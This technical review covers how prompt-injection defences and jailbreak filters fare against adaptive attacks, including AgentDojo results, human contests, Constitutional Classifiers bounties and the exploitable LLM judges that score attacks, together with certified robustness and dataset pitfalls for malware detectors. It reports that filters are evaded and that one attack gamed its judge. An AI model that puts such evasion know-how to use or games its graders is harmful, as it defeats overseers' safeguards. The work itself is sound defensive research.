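Eight of the defences, including all four filters, were tested against the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading text that may contain hidden instructions. The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The attack figures come from a subset of 80 cases, while the share of ordinary tasks completed comes from the whole benchmark. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The query counts cover only cases where the search succeeded within its limit of 800 queries.

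| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
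| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues say in their text that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The remaining defences did no better. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds instructions, and a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning also succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which rely on training, and against Data Sentinel, which relies on a secret. The developers of most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign.

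With only 80 cases, the gap between 90% and 94% could easily be due to chance. PIGuard's lead is larger, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether such gains would remain with the filters tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

The choice of agent can hide a filter's weakness. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter, while the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time both with no defence and with PromptGuard. A developer who tested PromptGuard on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score, even though the filter contributed nothing to it.

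The search had access to each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, which is more than most outsiders would see. Information about how the defence worked also helped. On Llama 3.3 70B, another language model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without that information and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its developer chose. They still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard, for instance, cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero.

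They left out systems that settle the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their cases, no injection could have changed such a plan. These systems suit fewer kinds of tasks.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues tested human attacks through an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, and they beat all 40 challenges.

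The automated search had also attempted 29 of the contest's scenarios, each a combination of a defence, a model and a task. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Its results varied a lot from run to run, so several runs would probably have succeeded in more scenarios. Only three people tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

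The average success rate of human attempts can be misleading. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. This is probably because the two versions of the challenge drew people of different skill, or because people had learned from one version what would work in the other, rather than because the filter helped attackers. Whether anyone succeeded, and how much effort it took, is more informative than the average.

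### When a language model marks the answers

Early studies of jailbreaks searched models' answers for particular phrases. Most now use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it is harmless, and that attackers can fool judges as they fool other models.

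A judge can also be biased towards a filter that resembles it. Suppose an attack draws 100 harmful answers from an unguarded model, and the judge recognises 80 of them as harmful. A filter that is a copy of the judge blocks exactly those 80. The judge labels the other 20 harmless, so the attack's measured success rate is zero. A better filter, whose mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, might block 90 of the 100. The judge would recognise about 8 of the remaining 10, so this filter would look worse although it let through half as many harmful answers. To detect this, subject experts need to read a sample of the answers that the judge labelled harmless.

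Automated attacks can exploit the judges that score them without anyone intending it. One of Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacks raised its score in a way that gave no evidence about the defence, which is one reason to check successes by hand.

People who are paid by the score also exploit flaws in the grading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, used software to list the key facts in answers from a model without safeguards and count how many appeared in each participant's answer. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Many of the best-scoring answers earned their marks through length, or answered a question that had been reworded until it was harmless. The study concludes that participants had mostly beaten the grading rather than the filter. Anthropic was interpreting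 a test of its own defense, but its conclusion implies that the count of successes was too high.

### A filter that outsiders attacked for money

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trained on examples a language model generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One filter screens the input and another the output.

Anthropic's filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested the filters, first with an invited bounty programme and then, in February 2025, with a public demo.

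| | Bounty programme | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

The bounty estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine answered more than six questions at half the unguarded model's detail, but none answered more than five at full detail. One report seemed universal until the researchers traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had correctly flagged an answer.

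The bounty system also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%. But Sharma and colleagues tested that version only with automated attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time with the filters and 86% without them. The paper's summary reports the thousands of hours of testing and the low refusal rate together, although they come from different systems.

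In the demo, nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The cash prizes were announced two days after the demo opened, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the money from that of the extra time.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap in the filter. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice making a weapon would need reliable help at many steps. With a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A persistent attacker could improve those odds by combining several jailbreaks. The argument doesn't apply to prompt injection, where one success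 may be all the attacker needs.

### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs and call the last one production-grade. A high-risk break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. A universal one gets answers to all eight. Compute is given relative to the first design.

| Design | High-risk breaks | Universal breaks | Attempts | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
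|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 4 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads input and output together | 2 | 1 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 0 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter (production) | 1 | 0 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production design needs little extra compute because its first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already computed while generating its answer. A separate language model scores the exchange only if the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores.

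The cost certainly fell, but it is less certain that robustness improved over the earlier designs. If the production system were no better than the first design, testers would expect 3.7 high-risk breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would see one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but one person may make thousands of similar ones. For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the top prize to $35,000, showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Those changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand, so the table may understate the improvement.

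The refusal rate includes any real attacks that the filter stopped, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic. Some users probably get more of them than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did. A chemist could therefore get many more false alarms than the average suggests.

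### What "no universal break in N hours" supports

About 1,736 hours of attack produced no universal break of the production system. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, the rule of three puts that rate below about one per 580 hours, with 95% confidence. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in about a week and a half, so even at face value the result doesn't rule out a break by a small, determined team.

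A report should give the longest individual efforts as well as the total hours, because some attacks take one person a long time to find. The only universal break of the single-filter design took its finder 100 hours. If 87 people each spend 20 hours on a system and then give up, they supply 1,740 hours without anyone getting far enough to find an attack like that. Participants averaged about 26 hours each in the first bounty and about 11 in the demo. The four universal breaks of the two-filter design took an average of 27 hours each, by their finders' own estimates.

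The prize in a paid test affects who takes part, and someone who wanted a weapon would value success differently from someone who wanted the prize. A participant who expects to need 100 hours and has a 10% chance of winning $35,000 would earn an average of $35 an hour, which may not attract the most skilled attackers. Sharma and colleagues also paid participants as soon as an answer was half as detailed as the unguarded model's, which gave them little reason to look for anything stronger.

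The participants' access made the filters easier to beat in some ways and harder in others. Participants in the first bounty received a description of the system and learned which of their answers had passed. In the demo, an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback, and the filters stayed the same all week. A real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked, while the company watched for accounts that kept triggering the filters. But participants had no copy of the filters to practise on.

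Attackers' skill and tools may matter most in finding universal breaks. The bounty on the two-stage design, which uses a small filter and a larger one, produced no universal break in 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the bounty found universal breaks in that design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert attack on the production version.

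## What a mathematical proof of robustness establishes

A certificate covers every change to the input in a stated set, including those no attack has tried. There are two main ways to produce one. Bound propagation calculates a limit on how far those changes could move an existing network's score. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input, and the size of the majority shows how much change the label can withstand.

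### Carrying intervals through a network

Bound propagation starts from the range each feature could take within the budget. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range each unit could produce. If the lowest possible score is above the threshold, no allowed change can evade the detector.

The toy network from the section on white-box attacks computes the score r(x₁ − x₂) + r(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.4), where r is a ReLU, and flags any file that scores above 0.35. The malicious file has the features (0.6, 0.2).

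| | Budget 0.04 | Budget 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| x₂ | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.26 |
| First unit | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| Second unit before its ReLU | 0.04 to 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.44 |
| Second unit after its ReLU | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0 to 0.44 |
| Score | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.28 to 0.96 |

With a budget of 0.04, the score can't fall below 0.36, so the file is certified. With a budget of 0.06, the calculated lower limit is 0.28 and the proof fails, although the file is safe. This limit is too low because the interval calculation adds the two units' minimums as if the units were independent. The minimums can't occur together, since the first requires x₂ to be 0.26 and the second requires it to be 0.16 or less.

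Convex relaxation avoids some of this error by bounding each ReLU with straight lines, which preserves the connection between units that share an input. Here r(z) is always at least z and at least z/2, so the score is at least (x₁ − x₂) + (2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.4)/2 = 2x₁ − 0.7. The x₂ terms cancel, and with a budget of 0.06 the score is at least 0.38. This bound certifies every budget below 0.075, at which evasion becomes possible, while plain intervals certify budgets only up to about 0.042.

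In a deep network, each layer's overestimate feeds into the next, so the final range can be too wide to prove anything. Developers usually have to train the network to keep its bounds tight, which can make it a worse classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) quotes the developers of one such training method, who found that many of their networks' weights became exactly zero. Computing the bounds also takes more time and memory as the network grows.

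### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so it works with a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps.

1. Add random noise to every number in the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Do this 100 times, classify each copy and note the most common label.
2. Classify a larger number n of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
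3. Calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true share of the vote. The chance that the true share is below p must be at most α.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. The proof guarantees that no change with an L2 norm below the radius alters the majority label.

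Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001 and all 1,000 copies get the label "malicious". If the true share of "malicious" labels were p, the chance of 1,000 agreeing votes would be p¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals α when p is about 0.9931, so the tester can use 0.9931 as the lower limit. Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23. With 900 agreeing votes, the lower limit would be about 0.867 and the radius about 0.56.

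The proof bounds how far the vote share could fall for any network that starts with the same share. An attacker's change shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues show that the share falls most when the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to that shift. In that worst case, a change of size d reduces the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of size 1 would still leave at least 68% of the votes for "malicious", and the share could not fall to one half until the change reached 1.23. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because a network with that flat boundary would have the same share and would change its label just beyond 1.23.

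The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network. The smoothed classifier returns the label the network gives most often across noisy copies of the input. Ordinary networks label noisy inputs badly, so developers also train the network on noisy copies of its training data.

### What limits the radius

More votes allow a larger radius, but with rapidly diminishing returns. The table gives the largest possible radius when σ is 0.5, α is 0.001 and every vote agrees.

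| Votes | Lower limit on the share | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

With 1,000 votes, even a model that labelled every possible input "malicious" could not get a certified radius above 1.23. A radius at that limit may therefore reflect how much computing the tester did more than how robust the model is.

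More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes inputs harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using 100,000 votes per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best noise level |
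|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change a single pixel value completely, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on a scale of 255. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Labelling one without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force it to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie. The operator of a mail system would have to decide in advance whether to deliver or block an attachment when the classifier abstains.

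The guarantee also weakens when the attacker's norm differs from the tester's. An L2 radius of 1.23 on a photograph of 150,528 numbers guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to 1.23/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one step on the 255-step scale. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that methods using only the vote share cannot certify large L-infinity radii on such inputs without a severe loss of accuracy. In addition to the vote share, the paper's method estimates how that share changes as the input moves, and so certifies a larger region for the same classifier.

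### Deleting bytes

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures changes to a program by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. It does so because adding 0.3 to a byte of a program makes no sense, and an L2 norm can't compare files of different lengths. To classify a file, the method deletes most of its bytes at random, classifies what remains, and takes a vote over many repetitions.

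Random deletion alone covers substitutions, insertions and deletions by an attacker. If the attacker substitutes r bytes and the random deletion removes all of them, the classifier receives the same input as it would from the original file. The same is true if the attacker inserts r bytes and the random deletion removes them, or if the attacker deletes r bytes that the random deletion would have removed anyway. If each byte has a probability q of deletion, all r are removed with probability qʳ, so the vote share can fall by at most 1 − qʳ.

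For example, with q at 99.5% and 100 edits, qʳ is about 0.61, so the share can fall by at most 39 percentage points. A file with 95% of the votes for "malicious" would keep at least 56%. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 138 edits at this deletion rate, because beyond that the share could fall below one half.

The table shows results for MalConv, the network that reads a program's bytes directly, on two collections of Windows programs.

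| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | None | 98.9% | No certificate |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

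All of these radii are at or just below the maximum that a unanimous vote could certify, so the deletion rate largely determines them. The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the data. Deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on the first collection and by 12 points on the second.

The best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. Huang and colleagues argue that this distance matters in practice because fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83% of matches when they ran a set of hand-written malware rules on real programs. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with small edits. The researchers also shifted the voting threshold to favour the malicious class, which raised that class's median certified radius to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy.

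Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, reply that 128 bytes is far too few, since leading attacks usually change thousands. The figures support this objection, since a radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the first collection, and four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried went well beyond the certified distance. In tests, the smoothed detector still did better than the ordinary one against four of the six attacks, but this advantage is not proven.

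Text filters can use the same method. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, deletes a larger share of longer texts, which can lose more words and still be recognisable. An attacker who lengthens a text also changes the deletion rate, so the method needed a new proof. On four tasks, including spam detection, AdaptDel increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over a fixed rate, and accuracy fell by at most about 2%.

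The paper also reports that the typical number of texts a certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, certifying only six or seven more edits would be enough to produce that increase, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by at least about 50,000.

### Voting by chunks

Attackers often put their additions in one place, such as the end of a program. Gibert and colleagues designed a certificate for this case. Their detector splits a file into chunks of equal size, classifies each chunk separately and takes a majority vote, with ties counting as malicious. The procedure uses no randomness, so the certificate has no error probability.

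Suppose a file has 196 chunks of 512 bytes, and the detector labels 130 malicious and 66 benign. An attacker who overwrites a single block of p bytes can affect at most p/512 chunks, rounded up, plus one more if the block starts partway through a chunk. Each chunk whose label changes from malicious to benign reduces the lead of 64 votes by two, so the attacker can affect 32 chunks without changing the verdict. Overwriting any single block of up to 31 × 512 = 15,872 bytes therefore cannot change the verdict.

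Insertions would normally shift all later bytes into different chunks. The detector prevents this by first padding each section of the program to a whole number of chunks, so inserted material occupies its own chunks. Each new chunk adds at most one benign vote and removes no malicious ones. The example file can withstand 64 new chunks, or 32,768 bytes.

These figures are more than a hundred times larger than the 137 bytes from random deletion, but they apply to a different attacker. If the attacker scatters two-byte changes across the file, each one can straddle two chunks, so the guarantee covers only sixteen changes, or 32 bytes in total. Huang and colleagues criticise an earlier chunk-based defence on these grounds, arguing that many published attacks aren't confined to one patch.

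Gibert and colleagues report that their detector withstood strong insertion attacks better than defences based on random smoothing. Its weakness is that each chunk has to be recognisable on its own. If a program's malicious code fills only a few chunks, the other chunks can outvote them even without an attack. An attacker can also exceed the guarantee's limit, since little prevents a malware author from appending 40,000 bytes instead of 32,000.

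### Scores that additions cannot lower

A monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises, has no such limit against attackers who can only add content. A developer can build one by requiring every weight to be zero or positive, because raising an input then never lowers any later value, including the score.

The toy file detector in the section on real files is not monotone, because adding a form lowered one malicious file's score from 2.8 to 1.3, below the threshold of 2. If the developer sets the negative weights to zero, that file keeps its score of 2.8 and the attack fails.

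The new weights cause more false alarms. A legitimate form that contains a link and a script that runs on a click also scores 1.3 under the original weights and 2.8 under the new ones, because it has exactly the same features as the altered malware. No detector that uses only these features could deliver one and block the other. The monotone Windows detector mentioned earlier had many false positives and a lower detection rate because it has to ignore signs that a file is benign in order to catch malware that imitates benign files.

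A small design error can also invalidate the guarantee. Many networks calculate separate benign and malicious scores and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the difference between the scores. Even if every weight is positive, added content can raise the benign score faster than the malicious one. Gibert and colleagues cite a proof that this design breaks the defence. They add that the monotone version of MalConv supplied for a public evasion competition had this fault, and that they could not reproduce the results of the original monotone design.

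Attackers who can do more than add content may still succeed. Encrypting the malicious part of a program, for example, may lower the values of the features the detector relies on.

### A recent certificate that stops at the features

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) claims certified robustness against metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code while keeping its behaviour. The detector uses 2,381 features of a Windows program. It makes 50 altered copies of the feature list, takes a vote and calculates a radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula.

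The resulting certificate covers feature lists within a certain L2 distance, called the radius, of the original. It would cover a rewritten program only if the program's features stayed within that radius, which the paper does not prove. With 50 votes and a noise level of 0.3, the radius cannot exceed about 0.3. If a feature is an unscaled count, adding one item changes it by 1, which already exceeds the radius.

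No proof covers the experiments with real files, and they were not very demanding. When the researchers rewrote malware with a program called PyMetaEngine, the smoothed detector caught 99.86% of the rewritten files and the undefended one caught 99.80%. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also corrupted the features at random. At the highest level of corruption, the smoothed detector caught 99.60% and the undefended one 84.14%. Random corruption is a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attacker.

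Even the feature-space proof is doubtful. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes normally distributed noise on every feature, but the training procedure, which the voting is meant to match, sets 20% of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. Suppose a detector flags any file in which one particular feature exceeds 0.5, and a malicious file has the value 0.505. The feature is unchanged in 72% of the copies and stays above 0.5 in about half of the 8% where it receives noise, so about 38 of the 50 votes are for "malicious". The formula gives a radius of at least 0.02, but lowering the feature by only 0.01 switches nearly all of those votes to "benign".

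### What a certificate leaves out

A valid certificate can still mislead the people who rely on it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that researchers describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change of label. These two distances are the same only if the current label is correct.

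If an attacker alters a malicious file until a smoothed version of the attachment detector labels it benign by a large majority, the procedure will certify that file too, guaranteeing that small changes do not make the detector flag it. Researchers have built such examples. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius that the classifier certifies around the wrongly labelled input.

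Cullen and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier that gives every input the same label with a vote share of 75%. Every input receives a certificate, even though the classifier cannot detect anything. They accept that adversarial examples may tend to have smaller certified radii, because they often lie close to a boundary between labels, but no theorem guarantees this. In their view, a missing certificate is the only reliable information an operator gets about a single input.

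Certificates can also help attackers. No change to an input within its certified radius can change the label, so an attacker who can see the radius can search only beyond it. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Cullen and colleagues' remaining concern is how people understand the word "certified". A manager who hears that a detector has guaranteed robustness may drop other precautions, although the guarantee might cover only small L2 changes and not, for example, a rotated image. They warn that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". They offer no user study showing how often this happens, so the risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

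### What certified accuracy proves

Cullen and colleagues accept the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but they expect misunderstandings to outweigh the benefit. A more precise reply is that a tester, unlike an operator, knows the correct labels. Certified accuracy counts an input only if its predicted label is both correct and certified, so certificates for wrong predictions do not increase it.

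Suppose the smoothed attachment detector flags 950 of 1,000 malicious test files and certifies 700 of those against any attack of up to 128 byte edits. It also certifies 30 of the 50 missed files as benign. The tester ignores those 30 and reports that the true positive rate on this test set is at least 70% under any such attack, including those not yet invented. With an error probability of 0.001 per file, the expected number of wrong certificates among the 1,000 files is at most one.

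An operator who receives an attachment labelled "benign, certified to 128 bytes" can't draw the same conclusion about that attachment, because it may be malware the detector missed or a malicious file altered by more than the certified distance. The 70% describes a population of attacks, and it applies to the deployed detector if attackers start from files like those in the test set and make no more than 128 edits.

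Cullen and colleagues' criticism therefore doesn't undermine certified accuracy as a measurement, and they acknowledge that the usual interpretation is correct when the true labels are known. The harder problem for malware is that the proofs assume a limit on what the attacker can change, while the attachment detector's threat model allows any change that keeps the file working, including unlimited additions and a complete rewrite. None of the methods described here proves that such an attacker would fail on even one file, so the certified true positive rate under that threat model is still zero.

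## Making the test data resemble deployment

Attacks and proofs both show how a detector handles a particular set of files. Suppose all the benign files used to train and test the attachment detector came from one company, whose documents contain metadata from its template, and all the malicious ones came from a public malware collection. The detector could score almost perfectly just by checking for the metadata. An attack that rewrote only the malicious code would fail because the detector ignores the code, and the tester would report excellent robustness. At any other company, the detector would flag most legitimate attachments, and an attacker who copied the metadata would get every malicious file through.

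### Common faults in security datasets

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) looked for ten faults in 30 papers from four leading security conferences. The table lists the faults that matter most for robustness claims, with an example of each.

| Fault | Example with the attachment detector |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data do not represent what the detector will meet | The public collection contains mass-mailed malware but no attacks aimed at one company |
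| Label errors | The labels come from antivirus programs, so malware that they miss counts as benign |
| Data snooping: the developer uses information that nobody would have in practice | The training set contains later variants of the malware in the test set |
| Spurious correlations: the model learns something unrelated to the task | The detector recognises the company's template |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tries the detector on live email |
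| Inappropriate threat model | The test leaves out attackers who know the detector or can tamper with its training data |

Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model, and more than half tested only in the laboratory. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults, and the papers discussed only 22% of the cases where a fault was present. Arp and colleagues chose papers they considered representative, so the percentages are a rough guide to the wider field.

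An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how much the source of the data can matter. They trained the Android detector DREBIN on 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. Researchers can easily end up with such a mix by accident, because in one widely used collection, about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten antivirus programs come from Chinese stores. When the benign and malicious apps both came from Google's store, the true positive rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

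With the mixed data, one of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com. The detector had partly learned which store an app came from. An attacker might exploit this by adding the address to a malicious app, but a test without that change would not reveal the weakness.

### Testing in order of time

Many researchers split their files into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split usually puts relatives of the test malware in the training set, including relatives that appeared later. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test:

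1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the benign and malicious files come from the same dates. Otherwise, the detector may tell them apart by age, for instance by which version of Android's functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test set matches the share in actual use, which they put at about 10% for Android apps. A higher share makes more of the alarms correct, as in the base-rate calculation.

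They applied these conditions to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives F1 scores for DREBIN and for MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another. All the tests used 10% malware.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
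| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Using a random split, with 90% malware in both the training and test sets, raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.97.

To summarise how a detector decays, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate the area under time, or AUT. If f₁ to f_N are the scores in N successive months, then

AUT = [ (f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_N₋₁ + f_N)/2 ] / (N − 1)

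A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1. Over 24 months, the AUT based on F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning detector that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN and the deep learning detector had scored similarly on random splits. DREBIN was better for the first few months, so the best choice depends on how soon the operator can retrain.

The AUT can hide a steep decline. A detector that catches 95%, 90%, 80% and then 60% of malware in four successive months has an AUT of 0.825, while one that catches 85%, 84%, 82% and 80% has an AUT of 0.828. In the fourth month, the first detector misses twice as much malware as the second, so a report should show the monthly scores too.

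Even these tests may have been too easy. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection, because the correct label was unclear. A deployed detector still has to judge such apps, and Arp and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later warned against removing uncertain files from test data.

Time-ordered testing also needs reliable dates. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, searched VirusTotal, a public scanning service, for the programs in its test over time and found only 33% of them. For 45% of the samples it considered, the VirusTotal submission date was later than the date the dataset's creator collected them. *EXE-Bench* instead used the timestamp inside each program, which a malware author can falsify.

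### Ordinary change and deliberate change

More recent data show how far a detector's performance can fall if nobody updates it. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from later years, up to 2025. A simple neural network had an average F1 score of 0.91 on apps from 2014, 0.43 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.28 on those from 2018 onwards. For a detector built from decision trees, the averages were 0.92, 0.40 and 0.36. The later scores varied widely from year to year.

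Part of the decline may come from an outdated threshold. In the last period, the neural network still gave a random malicious app a higher score than a random benign one about 81% of the time, compared with 97% in 2014. An operator who reset the threshold might recover some of the lost performance without retraining the model.

Kamol and colleagues found that benign apps had changed more than malicious ones, probably because Android and developers' habits had changed. Such changes can happen without anyone trying to evade a detector. But some of the change in malware is deliberate. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no scanner flags them.

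A time-ordered test includes both ordinary change in files and deliberate evasion. The evasion was aimed at scanners in use at the time, which may not include the detector under test, so a detector that holds up over time may still fail against someone who targets it. Testers can partly separate the two kinds of change by keeping the threshold fixed and tracking each error rate by month. If false alarms on benign files rise, ordinary change is the likely cause. If the detector misses more malware, either kind could be responsible, and testers have to attack the current version to find out how easily it can be evaded.

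Retraining reduces the decline but doesn't stop it. In one set of tests, Kamol and colleagues gave adaptive detectors the correct labels for 400 new apps each month. The better of two methods scored 0.96 on apps from 2014, 0.87 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.71 on later ones, where the other method scored 0.21.

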